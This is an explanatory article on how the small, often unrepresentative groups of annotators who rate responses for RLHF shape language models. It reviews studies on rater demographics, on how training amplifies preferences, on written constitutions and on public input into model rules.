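# The tyranny of the crowdworker: whose values annotators pass on to aligned language models

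## What is the "tyranny of the crowdworker", and how can a few raters affect every user?

A language model is a computer system that can write and converse because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Predicting the next word is different from answering a question well, so developers train the model further to behave in line with what some group of people intend, prefer or value. This further training is called alignment, and much of it has relied on ratings. People read two or more responses to the same request and say which is best, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like it. Anyone who rates responses for this purpose is an annotator. A crowdworker is an annotator on piecework or a short contract, usually hired through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Upwork.

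Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds* to argue that a few unrepresentative paid raters, working to a developer's instructions, shape how a model behaves for everyone. Whether that is a fair description depends partly on how training extends the choices of a few dozen people to millions of users, and partly on who those people were.

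### How ratings get into the model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in the year it launched ChatGPT, is a good example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage and gives the numbers.

OpenAI started with GPT-3, one of its earlier language models. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text users submit), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the base model, meaning the model before training on human ratings. Annotators then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the base model wrote most of those responses. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator label each comparison, so where people would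 have disagreed, the data mostly show one person's choice.

A separate reward model learns from these comparisons. It gives each response to a prompt a single score, which is higher the more likely the annotators would be to prefer that response. From then on, no human needs to read the responses. The base model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the base model slightly to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

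One term in the calculation holds the model back. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who had used the same method at OpenAI to train a summariser of Reddit posts, wrote the quantity that training maximises as follows (in simplified notation):

R = r − β × ln( p′ / p )

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, p is the probability that the base model would give that response, and p′ is the probability that the model in training gives it. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might produce only one type of response, or text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

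Everybody who uses the product then gets the same trained model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) give the example of a story-writing system. If its evaluators happen to like a certain sort of story, the system drifts towards that sort for all its readers. Ratings can also have a large effect on a model's responses. OpenAI's annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

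### The complaint

Kirk and colleagues objected to this arrangement on several grounds. There were very few annotators, "typically fewer than 100". They were "primarily based in the US", with almost no representation of other cultures, places or languages. Many papers gave few or no details about the annotators. Developers also often wrote detailed guidelines that defined a good response, so the annotators were applying the developers' standard as well as their own.

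Developers spoke of aligning models with human preferences or human values, as though there were one set of them. Drawing on the criticisms above, the paper argues that they were doing something narrower, fitting a shared model to its annotators and designers without saying so. It calls this implicit personalisation and describes the process as "haphazard and chaotic". It proposes personalising models openly instead, for each user and within limits.

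Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already conceded much of this. They wrote that InstructGPT followed "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers themselves, and said they were not claiming that these were the right people to ask. They also noted an influence that the word "crowdworker" leaves out. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the group was skewed towards the company's own networks. "Tyranny" is also an odd word for the position of someone who is paid to rate text under another person's instructions. The term describes the power of the ratings, regardless of who decided what they should reward.

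### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are made up to illustrate how an unrepresentative group of annotators could shift the responses users get.

Suppose a model could respond to a certain kind of request in two ways. Response A is cautious and refers the user to a professional, while response B answers directly. Annotators prefer A 70% of the time, but users would prefer it only 45% of the time.

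The reward model has to turn the annotators' choices into scores. OpenAI's reward models did this with what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every option a score and assumes that the chance of choosing one over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( r(A) − r(B) ) )

Solving the formula for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. If annotators choose A 70% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in favour of A. Ratings that matched the users' preferences would have produced a gap of ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, a slight lean towards B.

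So far the reward model has merely copied the annotators. The magnifying happens in the next stage, because training treats the score as something to maximise. With only two responses to choose between, a little calculus gives the mixture with the highest average R:

ln( p′(A) / p′(B) ) = ln( p(A) / p(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

Let the base model give A and B equally often, so that the first term on the right is zero, and let β be 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the gap by four, to 3.39, which corresponds to odds of about 30 to 1. The trained model gives the cautious answer about 97% of the time. With ratings that matched the users it would have given it about 31% of the time. Other penalty weights give other results:

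| Penalty weight β | How often the trained model gives A, with the annotators' ratings (70% for A) | The same, with ratings that match the users (45% for A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 12% |

The model reproduces the split among its raters only at a weight of 1. Below that, it overrepresents the majority's preference, and it would do so even if the panel were perfectly representative. In the third row, users who lean towards B by 55 to 45 would get B 69% of the time.

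Better ratings help fewer users than one might expect from the drop from 97% to 31%. If the model ignores who is asking, the annotators' version gives 45% of users the response they would have picked, and the version built on users' ratings gives it to 52%. A model that always answered B would reach 55%, the most that any single policy shared by all users can achieve. When opinion divides this evenly, close to half of users get a response they would not have picked, whatever the raters say. Correcting the sample of raters helps much more when the annotators disagree with a large majority of users.

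Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. The published weights are much lower than 0.25 (Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 and Ouyang and colleagues 0.02), and in theory either would make the model almost certain to give the answer annotators prefer. But developers stop training after a set number of rounds, whether or not the model has reached the theoretical optimum. The base model also matters. If it gave the cautious answer only 1% of the time, the same annotators and a weight of 0.25 would raise that to about 23%. Annotators have the most influence when the base model is about equally likely to give either answer.

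### Who the annotators were

Two statistics do much of the work in the 2023 paper's picture of a tiny workforce, and both match the original sources.

The more extreme case is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked things up in a text-only web browser before it answered. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. They hired 56 contractors, and the top five provided around half of the data. The annotators spent much of their effort checking whether an answer's references supported its claims, so the moral or political views of those five people probably influenced the data less than their share of it suggests.

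Anthropic's early work left raters more room for their own judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk to a model and choose the more helpful of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke it, the more harmful one. The crowdworkers were largely free to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers picked out their most prolific contributors, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The finished datasets held about 162,000 comparisons, so if the same share applied to all of them, each of the 20 made about 6,500 choices on average.

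The Anthropic team was larger than "fewer than 100", however. Its demographic survey has answers from 115 general workers and 28 "select" ones, so at least 143 people took part. That hardly weakens the complaint, since many occasional raters do little to dilute the influence of 20 busy ones. The share of ratings that comes from the busiest raters is a better measure of the problem than the number of raters.

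The phrase "primarily based in the US" is less accurate. It fits Anthropic, which recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and got about 80% of its data from them. The researchers had tried international workers but judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks. Among the general workers, 82% were white, compared with 68% of the select workers.

OpenAI's surveys found a different mix of annotators. On the summarisation project, 21 annotators answered a voluntary questionnaire. 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and the rest came from other countries, one person from each. Stiennon and colleagues described the group as more likely to be white and American, which is fair, although Americans were less than half. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered its survey. 52.6% identified as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as white, while 22% were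 Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The published table has no South Asian category, so "Southeast Asian" probably includes the Bangladeshis.

The sample is so small that 17% is only three people. The percentages also refer to nationality rather than residence, and Ouyang and colleagues describe their annotators in general as living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Still, the evidence suggests that InstructGPT's workforce was not mainly American. It is safer to criticize the choice of language, since more than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English.

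Later in 2023, the same four researchers and Andrew Bean published a survey of 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the papers had fewer than 100 people guiding or evaluating the model, and some evaluations used fewer than 25. Almost all of the 50 relied on crowdworkers. At least 13 also used their own authors, for instance to write example prompts or the principles a model should follow. Only nine documented their annotators well. The search for papers ended in February 2023, so the survey covers the field's first years.

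The survey's description of the workers is less accurate than its counts. It calls them overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking, aged 25 to 34 and holders of master's degrees. In the three workforces above, only a minority had master's degrees: 37% of respondents for InstructGPT, 23% for summarisation, and at most 10% and 14% in Anthropic's two groups, where the figures include other graduate and professional degrees. Anthropic's largest age band was 35 to 44. The error about degrees may come from Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, a badge for good past work on the platform, which Anthropic required. The survey also lists the Anthropic paper among those with fewer than 100 people.

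### What developers disclose now

None of these figures describes the people who rate responses today, and developers have published little newer data. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score the makers of large general-purpose models each year on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were especially opaque about their training data. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team raised the bar on several of its 100 indicators and added companies it had not scored before. But some companies also changed how they publish technical reports, where details about annotators used to appear. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*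 notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came out late.

Anthropic still mentions its crowdworkers in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues provisions in companies' documents, reproduces the passage from the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Workers hired through outside platforms help by "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and Anthropic commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working conditions. The passage doesn't include the number of workers, their countries or their areas of expertise. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section headed "Crowd workers", which takes up less than a page. By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 paper included a full table of the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity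 and education.

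## Does it matter who the annotators are, or do others decide?

The four researchers who criticized the "tyranny of the crowdworker" in 2023 later tested part of their complaint with a larger team. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial where they lived, and two about anything they liked. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Nobody told participants what a good answer looked like, so their ratings should reflect their own views more than commercial ratings reflect those of their raters.

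### Letting a few people choose for everyone

The team then used these ratings to simulate a small group choosing a model for a whole country. They selected a random group, took the model it rated highest on average, and imposed that model on everybody. They measured how well the model suited people by its average rating and by how often people picked its answer as the best on their screen. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members drawn from samples matched to the US or UK census on age, ethnicity and gender. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

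Smaller groups more often chose a worse model. Groups of US men chose models that suited the US population less well than those chosen by mixed groups, and restricting the panel to one group tended to leave everyone outside it worse off. All-white groups seemed to choose models that suited the US population better on average than those chosen by 100 representative people, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred an all-white panel, even though non-white participants did worse.

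These comparisons show which way of picking a group does better, but not by how much. One way beats another if, for any level of satisfaction, it is at least as likely to reach that level, even if the margin is very small. The groups also came from only a few hundred people per country. Two groups of 100 would typically share at least a third of their members, so the simulation probably understates how much newly recruited panels would differ.

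When US participants saw the most popular model's answer among the four on screen, they picked it 45% of the time. Picking at random would give 25%, so people did share some preferences, but no model won a majority.

PRISM is a limited test of the complaint. Its participants were English-speaking platform workers, and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. More importantly, the participants chose among finished models, and nobody retrained a model on their ratings. Choosing among finished models is a different kind of influence from supplying ratings for training, which can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

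### Training on one group's ratings

A more direct test is to train copies of the same model on different people's ratings. Three recent experiments have done this using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points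 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so these differences depend on its standards for toxicity and emotional awareness. The experiment is evidence that training on different groups' ratings changes a model's responses, but it doesn't establish which group's ratings were better.

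How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model. Keeping only the majority rating for each response cut it by 0.158, and using only responses on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. Averaging the ratings also leaves one number per response, but it cut toxicity by 0.229, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the smaller reductions. The 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and taking majority votes is more than double the gap between women's and men's ratings, and a developer chooses how to handle disagreement without consulting any rater.

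*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences, but from simulated raters. One copy of each model learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse, with the same questions and candidate responses. The copies then answered 160 new survey questions on which the two parties differ most. They chose different answers 12% of the time for Mistral, 21% for GPT-OSS and 41% for Qwen, and in all 15 pairs the mostly Democratic audience produced the more Democratic copy. Some of the disagreement could be random variation in training. In a single run with a smaller Qwen model, though, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions with separate audiences and on 3.8% when both learned from the general population.

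The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The simulated raters also agree with each other far more than people do, because every simulated Democrat prefers whichever available answer has the most support among Democrats. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity within each of their groups of human raters was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Törnberg and colleagues call their 90/10 split a stress test, and it is best read as showing that the mechanism works.

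The third experiment looks at first like good evidence for demographic balance among annotators. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery to pick 145 PRISM participants who matched US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one copy of a Llama model on this panel's ratings and another on the ratings of all 1,394 available participants. GPT-5.2 then judged which copy's answers better fitted a set of principles drawn up by about 1,000 US adults. The copy trained on the panel's ratings won 61.8% of the time.

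A second version of the method makes me-too explanations harder to accept.

On this explanation, the panel's copy won because the panel's members resembled the American public. But Sana and colleagues also trained a copy on everyone's ratings, weighting each person by their chance of landing on such a panel. They prove that this weighting has the same training objective as the panel method averaged over all possible panels. If demographic balance explained the panel copy's success, the weighted copy should have gained about as much, but it won only 52.0% of the time. The panel's copy also beat one trained on PRISM's own US sample (57.6%), although only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The researchers drew a single panel, so luck may explain part of its success. The panel's ratings seem to have helped, but perhaps not because of its members' demographic profile.

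### Why individuals can matter more than their labels

Other evidence suggests that demographic labels poorly predict how a person will rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 US annotators had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a Llama model to predict each person's rating of a text. Including the annotator's age, gender, race and education in the input improved predictions a little, while including an ID number for the annotator improved them much more. Neither helped for annotators absent from the training data.

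The small gain from demographics came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so their description worked as another ID number. Orlikowski and colleagues note, however, that a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues found demographics more useful than IDs.

On some questions, groups barely differ on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 people choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who also fears layoffs should admit it to a worried team. Men chose the more empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. American and English raters both chose it 42% of the time. Men and women might still disagree, by choosing empathy equally often but in different dilemmas. Most of the raters were American or British, and advice dilemmas leave out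 subjects such as abortion and religion, which PRISM included to elicit disagreement.

It may seem contradictory that labels say so little about raters when changing the raters can change the model. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose people vary in how often they prefer a cautious answer, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points within each of two equally large groups, and the groups' averages are 5 points apart. Knowing someone's group would explain only about 1% of the variation between people. Now draw two panels from the *same* group and compare their averages:

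| Raters on each panel | Typical difference between the panels (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 points |
| 20 | 8 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point |

When a developer hires only five raters, the choice of individuals matters much more than the group they come from. Individual quirks mostly cancel out among a thousand raters, but the 5-point difference between groups remains, and training can magnify it. The early datasets, in which five to 20 raters did much of the work, are near the top of this table.

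### Screening and instructions

However, developers don't hire annotators at random. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank responses, then compared the results with their own labels, so candidates who disagreed with OpenAI's staff were less likely to be hired. The researchers also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise.

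The successful candidates received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When values conflicted, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first while rating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two responses differently at the two stages without any change in their own values.

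OpenAI also checked whether its choice of annotators mattered. It split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that swapping some annotators for others would have changed little. But all of them had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what a differently chosen group, or one free to use its own judgment, would have taught the model.

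### What the base model brings

A reward model has leanings before it sees any ratings, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama favoured words of agency, such as "success" and "freedom", more than those built on Gemma, which leaned towards words of communion, such as "love" and "family". One developer had used the same preference data to build a reward model on each. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

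The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together. WebGPT's dataset was much smaller than that, though the figure may not apply to other models. It didn't apply to Alibaba's Qwen, which still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons.

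One-word answers are a narrow test, because a reward model that scores "love" above "freedom" might still score two long pieces of career advice the same way. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several words, but they didn't train chatbots with their reward models, so the effect on real conversations is unknown. Their reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been through instruction training, which could have introduced other people's preferences. But the same split appeared in the versions without that training, so the original training text is the more likely source.

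The KL penalty gives the base model a second way to influence the result. All this makes it harder to blame raters for a reward model's faults. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. The raters and the base model could each be responsible, and hiring different raters would address only the part that comes from raters.

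### Who writes the principles

Developers can also have a model do the rating instead of people. In this method, called AI feedback, the model compares responses, often against written principles. Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly this way since 2023 and calls its principles a constitution. It describes the version it published in January 2026 as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and says any other training should be consistent with it. Claude models use the document to write practice conversations and responses. They also use it to rank possible responses, a job crowdworkers did for the company in 2022. Anthropic can train later models on these conversations, responses and rankings.

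Anthropic doesn't publish what share of the ranking is now done by models. Fortune (2026) describes Claude critiquing and revising its own responses "rather than relying solely on human feedback", so people may still provide some of that feedback. Crowdworkers still do preference selection for the company, according to the system-card passage that ConductAtlas reproduces. Human ratings therefore still have a role at Anthropic, though it seems to be smaller and more supervised. Other developers may use a different mix of human and model ratings.

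*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five authors by name, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts, but its announcement mentions no public consultation on the text. The five named authors are fewer than the 20 or so crowdworkers who did most of the rating in 2022, so written principles may concentrate influence further. But they also make that influence easier to see, because anyone can read the constitution and object to a passage, whereas outsiders had no way to examine the crowdworkers' preferences.

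Even so, the authors don't decide everything. Anthropic chose to explain its reasoning in the document and rely more on Claude's judgment than on fixed rules, which leaves a good deal to the model that does the ranking. That model's judgment comes from its base model and earlier training, including ratings by people. Some of those crowdworkers' preferences may remain in that judgment, though nobody has measured how much.

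## Would a larger and more representative group of raters solve the problem?

Hiring a thousand raters instead of twenty would cancel out most individual quirks, and matching them to the census would give every large group its share of the ratings. Whether a developer should do either depends on what the ratings are for. A company, for example, doesn't need a national sample to decide whether its chatbot should sound cheerful.

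### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they try to judge each case as the designers would. In the evidence role, they tell the designers something the designers don't know, either a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide on the public's behalf, and the developer has reason to comply even when its own staff disagree.

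Suppose annotators have to rate whether a joke is offensive, and 60% say it is. Their role affects whom the developer should have hired and what it should do about the other 40%:

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | What the 60–40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does the joke break company policy? | Some annotators made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them |
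| Evidence (of community standards) | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would the community find it offensive? | The split is the finding, so the reward model should learn "60%" |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system refuse to tell it? | The majority may decide, if that is fair to the minority |

Coyne thinks a question about offensiveness usually calls for evidence of community standards. The designers' own taste can be enough for questions of tone and style, while the case for giving the public authority is strongest on political controversies. On factual questions, a representative sample could make the ratings worse, since ten pharmacists would judge a drug dose better than a thousand members of the public.

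Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of a representative panel. Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, and OpenAI screened its annotators for agreement with OpenAI staff. If OpenAI had screened a cross-section of the public in the same way, it would have turned away many of the people who made the panel representative. Coyne also warns that a developer could advertise its raters as independent while controlling their judgments, and so appear to share responsibility with them when it had kept that responsibility itself.

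Authority is the hardest role to justify for annotators. Nobody elects them, and Coyne accepts that they can claim authority only as a random and representative group. The developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

### When the responses are all alike

Even a perfectly chosen panel can only pick from the responses it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each.

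The researchers had picked three of the four responses to differ in their values. In some sets, one response leaned towards traditional values such as religion, one towards secular values, and one was balanced. Other sets contrasted "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, with "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Both contrasts come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama.

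The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models of the time and had GPT-4o place their responses on the same two scales. People in all five countries were spread widely around the middle. In English, almost every model was secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-minded than any of the models. The main analysis may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because it left out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama response.

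One of the paper's examples shows why this is a problem for training. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a response that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the best secular response, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The reward model then learns about warmth or length but not about faith. Recruiting more annotators who are religious would only produce more ratings of the same kind.

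Zhang and colleagues tested this on PRISM's prompts and responses. They replaced the participants' choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always tried to pick the response closer to a given value, such as traditional values, which simulated a panel of raters who all wanted the same thing. They then trained two Llama models on these choices using several standard methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning. The trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals only about as often as chance would predict. A panel made up entirely of traditionalists would therefore have barely changed the model, so a representative panel that included some traditionalists would have been unlikely to shift it toward their values.

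Developers usually get candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice, which changes the wording more than the values. To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. Under the old method, reaching 60% for traditional values would take at least 23 responses per request, if each were drawn independently. When the researchers repeated the training with the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

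GPT-4o both chose the training responses and scored the results, so part of the improvement may reflect how it identifies traditional values. Almost half the sets still had no survival response. But the experiment is good evidence for fixing the candidate responses before spending money on a more diverse panel. Meta did both, using the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides.

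### Ratings that aren't settled preferences

A more basic objection is that many ratings don't express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They found signs of both in ratings of language models. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

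Their other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two requests had the same meaning, an annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

The annotators' errors leaned in one direction, so they would not cancel out in a large panel as random errors mostly would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting from particular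 groups. Matching a panel to the census gets the right mix of people but doesn't ensure that they have stable views. Screening them for consistency may produce a panel that is stricter than the public.

Defenders of representative sampling can reply that the greeting is a poor test case, since nobody needs political representation on how a chatbot says hello. Ghafouri and colleagues classified repeated PRISM ratings and put every inconsistency on generic content of this kind in the "no real opinion" category. On value-laden content, people more often seemed to be weighing real considerations differently each time. Defenders can also argue that someone who prefers one response three times out of four still has a weak preference, and that it can be reasonable to train on it.

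The 18.6% figure also doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right. A person who rates almost everything at 95 will look consistent because there is little room left on the scale, and this could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

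The force of the objection depends on which of Coyne's roles the annotators have. If their ratings serve as evidence, unstable ratings are poor evidence. If the annotators have authority, changing their minds doesn't obviously disqualify them, just as voters don't have to pass a consistency test. But when answers depend on wording, whoever writes the questions, currently the developer, gains power over the result.

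### Combining ratings from people who disagree

Even if the panel is representative, the responses are varied and everyone has a firm opinion, the developer still has to turn their ratings into a single model. A larger sample measures the disagreement more accurately but doesn't resolve it. If 70% of people want a secular response to bereavement and 30% want a religious one, standard training pushes the model towards giving everyone the secular one.

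One alternative is the maximin rule, which chooses whatever leaves the worst-off group as satisfied as possible. In the made-up example below, a third response offers sympathy and asks whether the user has a faith or community to lean on. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 10.

| Response | Secular users (70%) | Religious users (30%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
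| Religious | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Asks about faith | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

Averaging selects the secular response, while maximin selects the one that asks about faith. Switching from the first to the second loses secular users two points and gains religious users three. With these scores, if religious users make up less than 40% of the population, the average will favour the secular response every time, even when the panel represents them properly.

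Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose on one question win on another. A group that holds minority views on many subjects has few such wins to make up for its losses. Coyne cites a training method by Shyam Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that, in the spirit of maximin, gives priority to the groups a model serves worst.

The rule also has problems. It ignores the size of the groups, so it would make the same choice if religious users were 1% of the population. Nearly everyone would then lose two points for the sake of very few. It also assumes that a 6 from one group means the same as a 6 from another. Someone has to decide which groups count, too. Age, gender and ethnicity are the obvious candidates, but Orlikowski and colleagues found that such labels are weak predictors of how an individual will rate a text, so protecting the worst-off demographic group could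 miss many of the people who are actually dissatisfied. Finally, maximin can choose the compromise only if some model has written it.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also consult the public about a model's written principles instead of asking thousands of people to rate individual responses. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

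In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the resulting principles and compared it with one trained on principles from Anthropic. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias across nine dimensions and did about as well at language and mathematics. It was a research model, and the members of the public who took part got no continuing say over Claude.

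OpenAI applied public input to its Model Spec, a published document that describes how the models in its products should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Three of the four responses were written to reflect different opinions, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend. All participants had to read English, and they didn't review the Spec itself.

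To compare their views with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec's text. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's training on human preference data probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from earlier raters. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

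The best-documented change is modest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains that wording. LLMBase also reports two proposals that participants supported but OpenAI didn't adopt. OpenAI rejected political content tailored to particular people, which had substantial support, because of the risk of mass targeting, and it put off erotica for consenting adults pending more research and product work.

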